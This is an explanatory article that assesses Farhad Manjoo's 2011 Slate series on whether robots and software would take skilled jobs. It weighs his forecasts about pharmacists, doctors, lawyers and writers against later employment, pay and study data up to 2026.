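# Farhad Manjoo's 2011 Slate series on whether robots and software will take skilled jobs

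## What did the 2011 series argue, and were economists right to doubt it?

*Will Robots Steal Your Job?* is a series of seven articles by Farhad Manjoo, then a technology journalist at the online magazine Slate, published from 26 to 30 September 2011. Manjoo argued that computers would soon threaten the jobs of highly educated people such as pharmacists, doctors, writers, lawyers and scientists. Most economists disagreed, believing that new technology moves people from one job to another without leaving them out of work for long.

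The articles contain three kinds of forecast. A capability claim is that a machine will be able to do a given task, an employment claim is that fewer people will find work in a field or that workers there will earn less, and an access claim is that a service will become cheaper or reach more people. One kind can come true without the others. For example, a pharmacy might buy a machine that counts pills without error, keep every pharmacist, and leave its prices unchanged.

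### The articles and their argument

Slate published the opening article and one on pharmacy on 26 September. The pharmacy article compared the career of Manjoo's father, a pharmacist, with a room-sized robot that packed pills in a San Francisco hospital. The next day's article was about doctors. Manjoo, whose wife is a pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from cells and tissue, described a computer that already helped to screen Pap slides for cervical cancer. Two articles covered writing, Manjoo's own trade. In one, Manjoo tried a program that picked web links in the style of the blogger Jason Kottke, and the other covered software that writes news stories. An article on lawyers and legal software followed on 29 September, and the series ended the next day with one on scientists and a program that finds equations in data.

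The general argument starts from job polarization, the growth of high-paid and low-paid jobs while middle-paid ones shrink, which the MIT economist David Autor had studied. Jobs for secretaries, administrative workers, repairmen and factory workers had been declining in several industrialized countries since the 1980s, and faster during the recession that preceded the series. Autor gave several causes, including weaker unions and a falling federal minimum wage, but put information technology first. Middle-skilled jobs consist largely of routine tasks, which follow steps regular enough to be written as rules for a computer. A tax preparer, for example, asks a fixed series of questions and does sums with the answers. Routine work is also easy to move abroad, so employers who cannot automate it can often hire cheaper workers there instead.

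Manjoo argued that the most educated workers now looked like the next to be replaced. Janitors, gardeners, food workers and home health aides do physical work, much of it face to face, for so little money that nobody gains much by building a robot to replace them. Professionals are expensive, and computers were getting better at language and at something close to human problem-solving.

Autor's research alone does not support this last step. High-skilled jobs had grown in his data because much of the work was not routine. For professionals to come next, either their work had to be more routine than it looked, or computers had to have moved beyond routine work. Manjoo argued both. In his pharmacy article, he wrote that a retail pharmacist goes through the same steps for each prescription, and pharmacists told him that the steps took little medical judgment. He made a similar argument about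 medical specialists, who may do one or two procedures all day. In his articles on law and science, he relied more on the other argument, that software had started to read documents and find patterns no one had written down as rules.

Manjoo predicted that within "the next decade", or by 2021, machines would be able to diagnose diseases, dispense medicine, handle lawsuits, make scientific discoveries and write news stories. In the pharmacy article, Manjoo also made a prediction about employment. Intelligent machines would spread through American workplaces within 10 to 15 years, a period that ended in September 2026, and pharmacists would be among the first highly skilled people to lose their jobs. Manjoo was more careful in the last Slate article, writing that some of the technologies might advance more slowly than predicted and a few might fail completely. Manjoo also conceded that humans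 had two strengths, since robots had trouble handling physical objects and were poor at face-to-face conversation. Manjoo expected more computing power to solve the first problem and thought conversation might come within reach "in decades to come".

Two weeks later, in *The robots are coming! The robots are coming!*, a commentary for the radio program Marketplace, Manjoo (2011) argued more bluntly that high-skilled work was the most vulnerable, because low-wage workers mostly do physical jobs that robots could not yet do well. Three years later, a law blog post, *A More Nuanced View of Legal Automation* (2014), called the series a "classic report" but doubted the forecasts about lawyers that had followed it.

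### The objection from farming

Economists call the belief that technology causes lasting unemployment the Luddite fallacy, after Ned Ludd, the machine-breaker of English legend. Their standard example is farming, which employed 41 percent of American workers in 1900 but only 2 percent by 2000, because machinery let a few people do work that had once taken many. Millions had to leave farming and learn other work, but food became cheaper, people spent the savings on other things, and other industries hired.

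Manjoo put this example to Martin Ford, a software developer who had self-published a book on automation, *The Lights in the Tunnel*, in 2009. Ford agreed that new industries would appear. The mistake, in Ford's view, was to assume they would need many workers. Google, Facebook, Netflix and Twitter were among the best-known companies of the previous decade and none had a large staff, since a new company now applies information technology from its first day. In the end only the least routine jobs would remain. (Slate at first printed this the wrong way round, as though the routine jobs would survive, and had to correct it.)

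Ford's examples are weaker than they look. Most people who left farms went to work in shops, schools, hospitals and offices, where households spent what they no longer spent on food, and few went to build tractors. So Google's small payroll is weak evidence about total employment, unless people spend the money they save by using Google on things that also need hardly any labor. Ford did expect that, and it is the most important part of his argument. If machines can do both the new jobs and the old ones, displaced workers may have nowhere to move to, but the example of four internet companies in 2011 was not enough to show whether machines could do the new jobs.

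Manjoo ended the series by arguing that anyone who feels secure must believe either that progress in computing will slow or stop, or that people will keep finding new jobs as machines take the old ones. Manjoo dismissed the first possibility, citing an estimate by the Yale economist William Nordhaus that computer performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since the days of manual calculation. Manjoo called the second "just a hope" for most people, because computers were improving at many skills at once, and many different jobs require those skills.

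Manjoo was right that computing would keep improving. But the dilemma leaves out a third possibility, that people keep the jobs they have.

### Why higher output need not mean fewer jobs

The number of workers a field needs is the amount of work customers demand divided by the output of each worker:

workers needed = amount of work demanded ÷ output per worker

Higher output per worker cuts jobs only where demand grows more slowly than output per worker. If a machine doubles what each worker can do, the field needs half as many people if demand stays the same, the same number if demand doubles, and 50% more if demand triples.

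Demand can grow for reasons unrelated to the machine, such as a larger or older population, or because the machine makes the service cheaper. Economists measure the second effect with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. If labor is the main cost and the whole saving reaches the customer, demand grows in proportion to *q* raised to the power *e*, and the number of workers in proportion to *q* raised to the power *e* − 1, where *q* is output per worker and *e* is the elasticity. Better machines therefore add jobs in the field if the elasticity is above one and remove them if it is below one. The elasticity for food is far below one, since nobody eats twice as much when bread costs half the price, and that is a good part of why farm jobs shrank so much.

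The farm example supports economists on total employment. But Manjoo was asking mostly about particular professions, and in 1900 the prospects for farmhands were poor.

Manjoo tended to treat demand as fixed. On doctors, Slate reasoned that as robots help each doctor do more, "there'll be less work for everyone", and salaries will fall. That follows only if patients want no more care than before. The problem is sharper in the article on lawyers, where Manjoo claimed both that software would bring legal help to the many people who cannot afford it and that fewer lawyers would do the work and earn less from it. Both claims can be true, but every new client adds to the demand for legal work, so the more clients software brings in, the more of the lawyers' work it must replace for the second claim to hold.

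This defense of existing jobs holds only where a person still does some part of each unit of work. Where a machine does all of it, output can grow without more workers, so higher demand will not bring the workers back. The series mostly described machines that did part of a job under supervision, and then forecast that the supervision would end.

### The first replies

Readers were the quickest to respond, leaving 496 comments on *Robot Workforce Threatens Education-Intensive Jobs*, a discussion thread on the technology news site Slashdot. One pointed out that far more people work now than before the automated loom. Another asked what happens once robots design the robots. A third thought a $400-an-hour lawyer with a robot assistant would beat a robot lawyer, however good the robot became, because the human could afford the same machine. This reader was describing complements, things that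 are worth more together than apart, and the argument holds as long as the human adds something.

Manjoo remarked that most economists did not take these worries seriously, and the economist John Horton replied "And rightly so" in *We can always get jobs working at the local robot factory*. Horton's counterexample was North Dakota, where new drilling methods had made worthless oil deposits profitable, driven unemployment close to zero and drawn in thousands of workers. The example shows that technology can raise the demand for labor, but it is not very relevant to the main worry, because drilling methods open up a resource and Manjoo was writing about machines that imitate skills.

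Other replies came from people whose own work was in question. A blogger writing as Mike the Mad Biologist, in *I Would Love It If a Robot Could Steal Part of My Job*, said that genomics already used robots and welcomed them because they are faster, more reliable and never bored. They would free scientists for analysis. The blogger also expected, and welcomed, less need for graduate students and postdocs as cheap labor, which is a claim about employment. Bernard (2011), in *Robopocalypse!*, written for Voice of America, admitted that software could write a decent baseball report but thought reporters' jobs were safe for now, because reporting means talking to people and noticing what they leave out. DeBord (2011), in *Robot Liberation, Machine Intelligence, and the Economy of the Future*, expected machines to merge with human workers more than displace them, and asked whether the machines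 should be paid.

Slate and the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, also held a public debate on 29 September. The speakers included Ford and the economist Tyler Cowen of George Mason University (Ford 2011). Robin Hanson, another economist, transcribed parts of it in *Tyler On Robots*. Cowen was less dismissive than the economists Manjoo had described. When asked for an optimistic case, Cowen said smart machines would raise output so much that people could live well on a little capital or a guaranteed state income, and that many would find work motivating and cheering up others. Manjoo objected that a society might adjust to this over a hundred years but hardly over twenty. Cowen expected a long transition, noting that chess had taken computers decades and that the best humans still won at Go. (A program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016.) When pressed to drop the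 optimism, Cowen said results would vary a great deal by country and by how politics responded, and that some people would do very badly.

Autor, whose research supplied the first step of Manjoo's argument, did not accept the conclusion either. *Legal automation*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes Autor as seeing "no reason to think that technology creates unemployment". On the harder question of whether technology leads to better jobs, Autor answered that it does not always do so.

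### What happened to jobs that were supposed to be at risk

The best test of the objection for the years just after the series is a 2022 study by Michael Handel of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Handel collected occupations that widely cited books and papers on automation had described as under threat, and checked what had happened to employment in each. He had usable figures for 27 occupations. Older computers had posed little threat to ten of them, such as truck drivers, translators and surgeons, so any sharp fall in employment there would point to robots or AI. Earlier software and the internet had already affected the other 17, including lawyers, journalists and cashiers.

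| Group | Projected change in jobs, 2008–18 | Actual change, 2008–18 | Projected change, 2019–29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 occupations exposed mainly to newer AI and robots | +8.7% | +13.9% | +5.8% |
| 17 occupations also exposed to older computing | +7.1% | +2.7% | −1.8% |
| All 27 | +7.8% | +7.5% | +1.6% |
| All US jobs | +10.1% | +6.6% | +3.7% |

As a group, the jobs that writers on automation had identified as endangered grew slightly faster than jobs overall. According to a well-known forecast, 47 percent of US jobs were at risk over about twenty years. Handel calculated that an occupation shrinking on that scale would lose about a quarter of its jobs each decade. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15 percent of occupations, accounting for 9 percent of jobs, declined that fast.

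Employment in some occupations changed much more than the averages. Jobs for interpreters and translators grew by 49 percent from 2008 to 2018, as machine translation became good. Jobs for computer programmers fell by 41 percent and jobs for reporters and news analysts by 28 percent, though the bureau had projected falls of only 3 and 6 percent. Handel attributes much of the programmers' loss to offshoring and the journalists' to the internet's effect on readership and advertising. Jobs for surgeons fell by 30 percent, probably not because of robots. These figures are therefore poor evidence of whether machines took jobs, because jobs can disappear for other reasons and an occupation that grew might have grown faster without machines.

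The study does rule out a general acceleration of job loss in the threatened occupations up to 2019. That covers most of Manjoo's decade, and for that period the economists were right about employment overall. The study measures jobs but not pay, so it doesn't test the half of the employment claim that concerns earnings. It also ends before generative AI (models that are trained on large bodies of data and produce text, images or code on request) came into wide use at the end of 2022.

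### Employment in 2025 and 2026

American unemployment was around 9 percent when the series appeared and 4.0 percent in November 2026. The lower rate does not suggest that many professionals lost their jobs to machines over those fifteen years.

The rest of the November report is worse. According to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), economists had expected a gain of 90,000 jobs, and revisions lowered the totals for September and October by another 78,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, writes that unemployment fell because people left the workforce, which shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by a million over the year. People who have stopped looking for work don't count as unemployed. Hourly pay rose 3 percent in a year while prices rose 3.7 percent, so the average worker's pay bought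 less.

One month of job figures is not enough to show that AI is taking jobs. *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (Brown, 2026) reports that payrolls fell by 156,000 in February and rose by 214,000 in March. Economists also disagreed about what the November figures meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, quoted by Rainey, called the report "awesomely strong" and blamed the lack of new jobs on a lack of people to fill them. The figures by sector give little support to an explanation based on AI. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, while health care gained 17,000 and manufacturing, helped by investment in AI, gained 13,000.

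Counting the layoffs that employers attribute to AI would be a more direct measure, but the count could be too high or too low. A struggling company may prefer to tell investors that it is cutting jobs because it is adopting AI, and a company that is replacing people with AI may do so by leaving vacant posts unfilled, which a count of layoffs would miss.

Some heads of AI companies have softened their forecasts. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about work, reported in 2026 that Sam Altman of OpenAI was "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic now spoke of AI replacing large parts of jobs instead of whole ones. Newport also interviewed small-business owners and found them using AI to build rough tools for their businesses, of the kind a capable summer intern might build. A few interviews are weak evidence about the whole economy,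 and executives have reasons to sound reassuring.

The strongest evidence on Manjoo's side concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that after late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed work, even after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The pattern fits employers keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners. Manjoo had forecast something like it for law, with more and more new attorneys failing to find work.

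A 13 percent relative fall in one age group can occur while the national total barely changes. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), from Yale's Budget Lab, compared changes in the mix of occupations since the release of ChatGPT with those during earlier waves of computing, and found no discernible disruption across the labor market as a whole. Both studies stop in 2025, before AI agents could routinely finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

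## Have machines replaced pharmacists and specialist doctors?

Machines now count and pack a large share of American prescriptions, but the country had 18 percent more pharmacists in May 2025 than in May 2011. Specialist doctors have kept their jobs too, although software helps read cervical slides and mammograms. In health care, Manjoo's claims about what machines could do have held up much better than his claims about employment.

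### The pill-packing robot

Swisslog built PillPick, the robot in the pharmacy article, and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) installed it in 2010. Staff load it with boxes of medicine. A suction arm picks up one pill at a time, sometimes missing and trying again, and the machine seals each pill in a barcoded plastic bag. It then binds each patient's bags onto a plastic ring, which according to UCSF (2011) holds 12 hours of medicine. A nurse scans the barcode when giving the drugs.

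Manjoo reported in Slate that the robot had cost $7 million, could dispense more than 10,000 doses a day and had filled 350,000 prescriptions without an error. UCSF gave the same number but said it referred to doses, and one prescription can cover many doses. At full capacity the robot could dispense 350,000 doses in 35 days, so the test was shorter than it sounds.

Before UCSF installed the robot, about half of its more than 100 pharmacists handled and checked the drugs going out to patients. Nearly all of them moved to other work, such as preparing intravenous drugs and adjusting patients' treatment, and the hospital laid off none. Manjoo noted that the robot cost less than a year's pay for all the pharmacists. But UCSF kept paying the pharmacists it reassigned, and fifty pharmacists at the national median of $111,000 cost about $5.6 million a year. In effect, the hospital bought more accurate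 packing and more of its pharmacists' time for patients.

*Robots Are Now Handling Pills*, a report by the radio station KQED after the robot had run for five years, gives much smaller numbers. Seven technicians used to gather the drugs, with three or four pharmacists supervising, and the robot cut this to two technicians at most. The two sets of figures may measure different things, such as the number of people on one shift and the size of the whole staff. If KQED's figures are more accurate, the robot mainly saved the labor of technicians, who earn far less than pharmacists.

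Manjoo thought retail pharmacists were in more danger of being replaced than hospital pharmacists. In a drugstore, a technician types in the prescription, and the pharmacist checks the entry and any warning about drug interactions. Either of them counts the pills, and the pharmacist compares them with a picture on the screen. Many customers decline the pharmacist's advice at the end. Pharmacists spend much of their remaining time arguing with insurers and answering the phone, which doesn't take four years of pharmacy school. A retail robot cost about $200,000, less than two years of a pharmacist's pay. One pharmacist told Manjoo that most of the profession had work only because the law requires a pharmacist to be present. Manjoo expected the law to change once people saw that robots were better.

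Safety was part of the case for robots. Manjoo cited a study that found one error in every 55 prescriptions at traditional drugstores, against one in 1,000 at an automated mail-order pharmacy. KQED cites a Houston medical center whose pharmacists made almost five errors per 100,000 prescriptions. The drugstore rate is about 1,800 per 100,000, more than 300 times the Houston rate. Pharmacists in Houston can't be that much better, so the studies must have counted different things as errors. Comparisons between people and robots are unreliable unless they count errors the same way for both.

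Pharmacists replied that robots would free them to look after patients. Jamie Gutierrez, a hospital pharmacist in Texas, described a team that checks every day whether patients' kidneys can cope with drugs such as anticoagulants, which can cause serious bleeding. Manjoo accepted that such teams reduce complications but doubted that they could employ every pharmacist, since two-thirds worked in retail and customers were already taking simple questions to Google. Marilyn Stebbins, a pharmacy professor at UCSF, later similarly warned KQED that pharmacists would lose work to automation, which is cheaper, unless they proved their value in new roles. By then, California had let trained pharmacists prescribe nicotine replacements and hormonal birth control but had not arranged to pay them for it.

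### The overdose

In *The Digital Doctor* (2015), the UCSF physician Robert Wachter describes how the hospital gave a 16-year-old, Pablo Garcia, 38½ antibiotic pills instead of one. The robot that packed them was almost certainly the one Manjoo saw. A passage quoted on Rough Type, the technology writer Nicholas Carr's blog, describes a $7 million machine, installed at UCSF in 2010, that binds bar-coded packages with plastic rings.

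Salber (2015) explains in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* that the error began with the ordering software. A pharmacist asked the doctor to correct an order to 160 milligrams. The doctor typed 160, but the software kept the earlier entry's unit, milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Since one pill was the right dose, the new order came to one pill for every kilogram the patient weighed.

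The robot packed exactly what the order specified, on about six rings. A hospital pharmacist told Wachter that UCSF had stopped having a pharmacist check the robot's work because the machine was so expensive and so accurate. The nurse was working on an unfamiliar ward, and the patient's mother had told her son to expect a lot of pills before a planned procedure. In The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016), the nurse recalled thinking he was a good kid for taking them all. Hours later the patient had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he recovered.

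Carr argued that a pharmacist or technician packing the pills by hand would almost certainly have noticed. That is plausible, since few people could count out 38½ antibiotic pills for one dose without wondering why. But the nurse also handled the pills, and gave them anyway. Even so, the director of UCSF's robotic pharmacy told KQED that the robots had worked for five years with 100 percent accuracy, which is true if accuracy means matching the order. Manjoo's error figures measured the same thing, so they left out the mistakes that a person catches while doing a dull job.

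The robot also did not do all of the hospital's packing. In *The Robot*, a chapter of the book posted on O'Reilly's site, Wachter describes technicians pouring pills out of bottles by hand at a smaller pharmacy on UCSF's seventh floor.

### Pharmacists' jobs and pay

The government projected that the need for pharmacists would grow by 17 percent in a decade. Manjoo doubted this, but the projection turned out to be about right. The table combines the Bureau of Labor Statistics' counts, which leave out the self-employed, for May 2011, May 2020, May 2023 and May 2025.

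| May of | Pharmacists | Mean annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 272,320 | $112,160 |
| 2020 | 315,470 | $125,460 |
| 2023 | 331,700 | $134,790 |
| 2025 | 321,970 | $140,920 |

Pharmacists held about 2.1 of every thousand American jobs in both 2011 and 2025. The forecast that pharmacists would lose jobs early was therefore wrong for Manjoo's ten years and, on figures to May 2025, for nearly all of the fifteen.

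Pharmacists' pay gives Manjoo's argument more support. The average salary rose 26 percent between 2011 and 2025 while consumer prices rose about 42 percent, so it bought roughly 12 percent less. According to Drug Channels' *Pharmacist Salaries and Employment* (2026), an annual review of the bureau's data, pharmacists earned 30 percent more than the average health professional in 2025, down from 54 percent more ten years earlier.

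Retail jobs have also shrunk. Drugstores, supermarkets and mail pharmacies employed 162,000 pharmacists in May 2025, the fewest in Drug Channels' figures, which begin in 2010, and 14 percent below the 2017 peak. Hospitals employed 102,000, up from about 62,000 in 2011. Although this increase looks like the move to patient care that pharmacists had predicted, some of it is in dispensing. Drug Channels attributes part of the growth to hospitals opening their own specialty pharmacies, which sell expensive drugs for complex diseases. The bureau's data don't record what work each pharmacist does.

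The losses in retail are hard to blame on robots. The two remaining national drugstore chains have closed nearly 3,000 shops since 2018 because of thin margins on drugs and weak sales of everything else. Pharmacy schools may also have held pay down by training too many pharmacists. A paper in a pharmacy education journal had warned of more than 40,000 surplus graduates by 2022.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Pharmacists*, a guide to the occupation, projects that employment will grow 5 percent from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3 percent for all jobs. The bureau expects the growth to come from hospitals and clinics, with limited demand in retail as companies merge and more customers order online or by mail.

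### Filling plants and remote pharmacies

In 2011, drugstore chains already had central plants that filled prescriptions for many stores, and Manjoo was right that they would matter more. Walgreens reported in 2025 that 12 robotic plants filled more than 3.5 million prescriptions a week for over 5,000 stores. According to Chain Store Age's *Walgreens reportedly expanding robotic prescription micro-fulfillment*, the plants fill about 40 percent of prescriptions at the stores they serve. Pharmacists in the stores still fill urgent orders and controlled drugs by hand.

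Walgreens expanded the network while it was struggling to hire pharmacists, as Supply Chain Dive reported, and hoped that less repetitive work would attract applicants. A chain that automates to cover vacancies does not displace anyone at first, but the robots may reduce the number of pharmacists it wants once hiring becomes easier.

Manjoo expected a bigger change from telepharmacies, where customers collect medicine at a site with no pharmacist but can talk to one by video. In 2011 only a few states allowed them, in rural areas, but Manjoo predicted that regulators would loosen the rules until pharmacists like Manjoo's father were no longer needed. Regulators have loosened the rules slowly. Rural Health Research Gateway's *Telepharmacy Rules and Statutes* (2020) counted 21 states that authorized telepharmacy and called its recent spread modest. Colorado dropped its 20-mile minimum distance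 from other pharmacies in 2022. Ohio's rules, in force since April 2026, require new sites to be at least ten miles from any existing pharmacy unless the applicant can show a need, according to the Ohio Board of Pharmacy's *Terminal Distributor (TDDD) Remote Dispensing Pharmacies*.

The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP) now advises against any such distance limits. Its *Telepharmacy Regulation in Transition* says that states with looser rules have reported fewer "pharmacy deserts", places with no pharmacy nearby. This supports Manjoo's claim that there would be more places to get medicine. His claim that fewer pharmacists would staff them is harder to assess, because rules like Ohio's steer telepharmacies toward places that would otherwise have no pharmacist. States that allow telepharmacies still require a licensed pharmacist to supervise them, so the legal protection has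 weakened but not disappeared.

### The Pap slide computer

Manjoo's main example in medicine was the BD FocalPoint, a computer that screens Pap slides, which hold cells from a woman's cervix. A cytotechnologist, a specialist without a medical degree, looks for signs of cancer, and a pathologist examines the slides that look abnormal. About 90 percent of slides are normal. The FocalPoint scans for more than 100 visual signs of disease, ranks the slides by risk and marks ten areas on each for a person to check.

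Slate reported that in one study, staff found 79.2 percent of abnormal slides without the computer and 85.8 percent with it, which cut the share they missed by about a third. An examiner could check 80 to 90 slides a day by hand and 170 with the computer. A group of laboratories that receives 10,200 slides a day therefore needs 120 examiners working by hand at 85 slides each, or 60 using the computer.

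However, the 60 people no longer needed are cytotechnologists, not the doctors Manjoo wrote about. Pathologists mainly see the abnormal slides, so a computer that helps find more of those gives them more work.

A change in medical advice then reduced the work more than the computer had. In 2012 the main American guidelines advised against yearly Pap tests, which had been common, and recommended testing most women every three years. If all the women in the example switched from yearly tests, the laboratories would receive 3,400 slides a day. They would need 40 examiners working by hand, which is fewer than they would need with the computer and yearly tests, or 20 if they also used the computer.

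Doctors also began to replace the Pap test itself. Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes nearly all cervical cancer, and a laboratory machine can detect the virus's genetic material without anyone looking at cells. The Food and Drug Administration approved an HPV test as a first screening step in 2014, and in 2018 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening, accepted HPV testing alone every five years for women aged 30 to 65. A laboratory may then need to examine slides only for women who test positive. Manjoo expected computers to get better at reading slides, but the HPV test was a larger threat to slide readers because it left far fewer slides to read.

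### Mammograms and the demand for radiologists

Manjoo's other example was ImageChecker, software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Two radiologists who read the same mammogram independently find more cancers than one, and Manjoo cited a 2008 study as evidence that the software could replace the second. That matches *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (2008), a British trial by Fiona Gilbert and colleagues that covered about 31,000 women. Two readers found 199 of 227 cancers, and one reader with the software found 198. The single reader called back slightly more women for further tests, 3.9 percent compared with 3.4 percent for two readers.

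The software did worse in ordinary American practice, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram and the software was added to that reading. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Constance Lehman and colleagues, 2015) compared results for more than 320,000 women. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without the software. So in 2011 Manjoo was extrapolating from a tool that was not helping most of the radiologists who used it.

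Newer AI is much better. In a Swedish randomized trial called MASAI, software scored each mammogram for risk, and clinics sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two. In 2025, Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported that, among about 106,000 women, this cut readings by 44 percent compared with having two radiologists read every image. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group. Finding more cancers is useful only if those cancers matter, so the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings. A 2026 follow-up in *The Lancet* reported 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so the saving in labor did not come from missing dangerous tumors.

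Software can now replace the second reader for most mammograms, as Manjoo claimed in 2011 based on one study. This matters most in Europe, where two readers are standard. An American clinic that uses one radiologist per mammogram would have to let software read some images alone to save the same labor.

American radiologists are in short supply. Deena Mousa (2025), in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, reports that diagnostic radiology training programs offered a record 1,208 places in 2025 and that radiologists' average income had reached $520,000, up 48 percent since 2015. Demand has so far grown faster than output per radiologist, because doctors order more scans as scans become quicker and more useful. Radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures.

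The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives a lower figure for pay, partly because it excludes partners in unincorporated practices. In May 2025 it counted 26,770 radiologists earning $381,530 on average, 11,110 pathologists earning $285,420 and 107,510 family doctors earning $255,820. Radiologists still earn about 50% more than family doctors, though they should have lost much of that lead if machines had cut the demand for specialists as Manjoo expected. The evidence on surgeons is less clear. Manjoo thought robots would let one surgeon do the work of several, and the number of surgeons' jobs did fall in Handel's study, though probably for other reasons.

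### Is talking to patients safe work?

Manjoo argued that family doctors were safer from automation than specialists because they deal with every kind of complaint and learn what is wrong through conversation. Sarah Kramer, a family doctor near Seattle, told Slate that patients who had looked up their symptoms online came in ready for a deeper discussion. Manjoo added that patients lie, forget important facts and are stubborn, and that no robot could treat such people.

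The medical press of 2011 mostly repeated Manjoo's argument. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are Robots Coming After Specialists' Jobs?* repeated the Pap figures without disputing them. Fierce Healthcare's *Will technology take docs' jobs, salaries?* also summarized the article, but wrongly described many of the tools in use for mammograms and Pap tests as still at the concept stage. Miliard's *Robot, MD* included some reassurance from people working on Watson, the IBM computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. An IBM physician said that Watson was not meant to replace anyone, and the radiologist Eliot Siegel compared it to a medical student, helpful but prone to obvious mistakes. They were right about Watson, and IBM sold much of its health business in 2022. But a company's intentions for one product are weak evidence of what later machines will do.

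Computers did learn to hold a conversation. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tao Tu and colleagues at Google (2025) had actors play patients in 159 cases and consult either a chatbot or one of 20 primary care doctors by text, without knowing which. The chatbot diagnosed more accurately. Specialists who reviewed the consultations rated it higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors did so on 25 of 26. The format favored the chatbot, because doctors don't usually consult by text and couldn't see or examine the patients. The actors also knew their symptoms and had no reason to hide them.

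Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) tested that last point in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to identify what might be wrong. Language models given the full scenarios named a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people who used a search engine or any other source they chose. Those consulting the models often left out details the models needed, as Manjoo said patients do. Both experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so they probably understate what the software can do now. But a model still needs the patient to supply the facts, while a family doctor can get some of them by looking at the patient.

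## Has software replaced lawyers and writers?

Lawyers and writers both work with language, which computers handled badly in 2011 and now handle well. Even so, the number of American lawyers has grown. Newsrooms have shrunk, but most of the job losses came before software could write much beyond game recaps and earnings reports.

### Three kinds of legal software

Before a trial, each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents, and e-discovery software does much of the reading. The simplest programs search for keywords, while better ones look for patterns of behavior, for example in all of a company's email. According to Slate, the programs were faster and cheaper than the first-year associates who used to do this work, and about as accurate.

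Other programs draft documents the way tax software fills in a return. The user answers a series of questions, and each answer determines the next question and which clauses go into the document. Matt Kesner, the chief information officer of the Silicon Valley law firm Fenwick & West, told Manjoo that such a system had cut the paperwork for incorporating a startup from between 20 and 40 billable hours to a handful.

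Daniel Katz, then a law professor at Michigan State University, was working on a system to predict the outcomes of cases. It would compare a new lawsuit with thousands of finished ones and calculate how often similar claims had succeeded. Lawyers mostly estimated their chance of winning by instinct. In Manjoo's invented example, a company accused of infringing a patent can settle for $10 million or spend $5 million on its defense. If losing would cost another $30 million, fighting is cheaper on average only when the chance of winning is above five in six.

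Katz needed case records, and the federal courts charged for access to them. Lex Machina, a company that grew out of a Stanford project, had already collected records of more than 100,000 patent and trademark suits. The data showed plaintiffs winning more at trial in Northern California, where patent lawyers had believed courts favored defendants. Nobody was yet using the collection to predict individual cases. In 2017 Katz and two colleagues published a model that correctly predicted about 70 percent of US Supreme Court decisions over two centuries. The Supreme Court keeps unusually good records, so the method may do worse on an ordinary patent suit.

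Manjoo predicted that software would cut lawyers' prices and the demand for their work, and that many firms would close. He also predicted that it would make legal help available to people who could not afford a lawyer but needed to fight a mortgage lender, draw up a contract or sue for child support. Katz imagined a lawyer supervising the machines and serving thousands of clients online.

### How many hours could software save?

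*A More Nuanced View of Legal Automation*, a 2014 post on the law blog Balkinization, doubted the forecasts about lawyers. It distinguished software that substitutes for lawyers from software that complements them. The law professor who wrote it pointed out that lawyers had prospered through word processing, legal databases and standard forms. The forecast that put 47 percent of American jobs at risk had also classed legal careers as low risk. Al Gore had said that an algorithm let one first-year lawyer do research that once took 500, and the professor asked readers to help find that algorithm. Lawyers' past prosperity is reassuring about tools that leave the reasoning to them, but less so about tools that do some of it.

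In *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, Remus and Levy (2017) estimated how much of lawyers' work software could do. They used invoices that law firms had sent to corporate clients between 2012 and early 2015, worth $2.31 billion in 2014 alone. Each entry had a code for the type of work. They sorted the work into 13 tasks, judged how far software could take over each, and assumed a percentage saving. The table applies their assumptions to the hours billed by firms with more than 1,000 lawyers.

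| Type of work | Share of hours | Assumed saving | Share of all hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review in discovery | 4.1% | 85% | 3.5% |
| Legal analysis, research, drafting, due diligence, case administration | 39.7% | 19% | 7.5% |
| Legal writing, fact-finding, advice, negotiation, court work and other tasks | 56.0% | 5% | 2.8% |

The savings add up to almost 14 percent of lawyers' hours. Remus and Levy, who used the 2014 hours, calculated a 13 percent saving if firms adopted all the technology at once. They thought adoption over five years was more realistic, which would reduce hours by about 2.5 percent a year if the amount of legal work stayed the same.

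The billing data are good, but the assumed savings are much less reliable. Remus and Levy took the 19 percent figure from a study of a bank and the 5 percent figure from a study of electronic medical records. Their data also left out lawyers who practice alone. These lawyers make up about 40 percent of the profession, and many of them write the simple wills and divorce agreements that an online form can replace.

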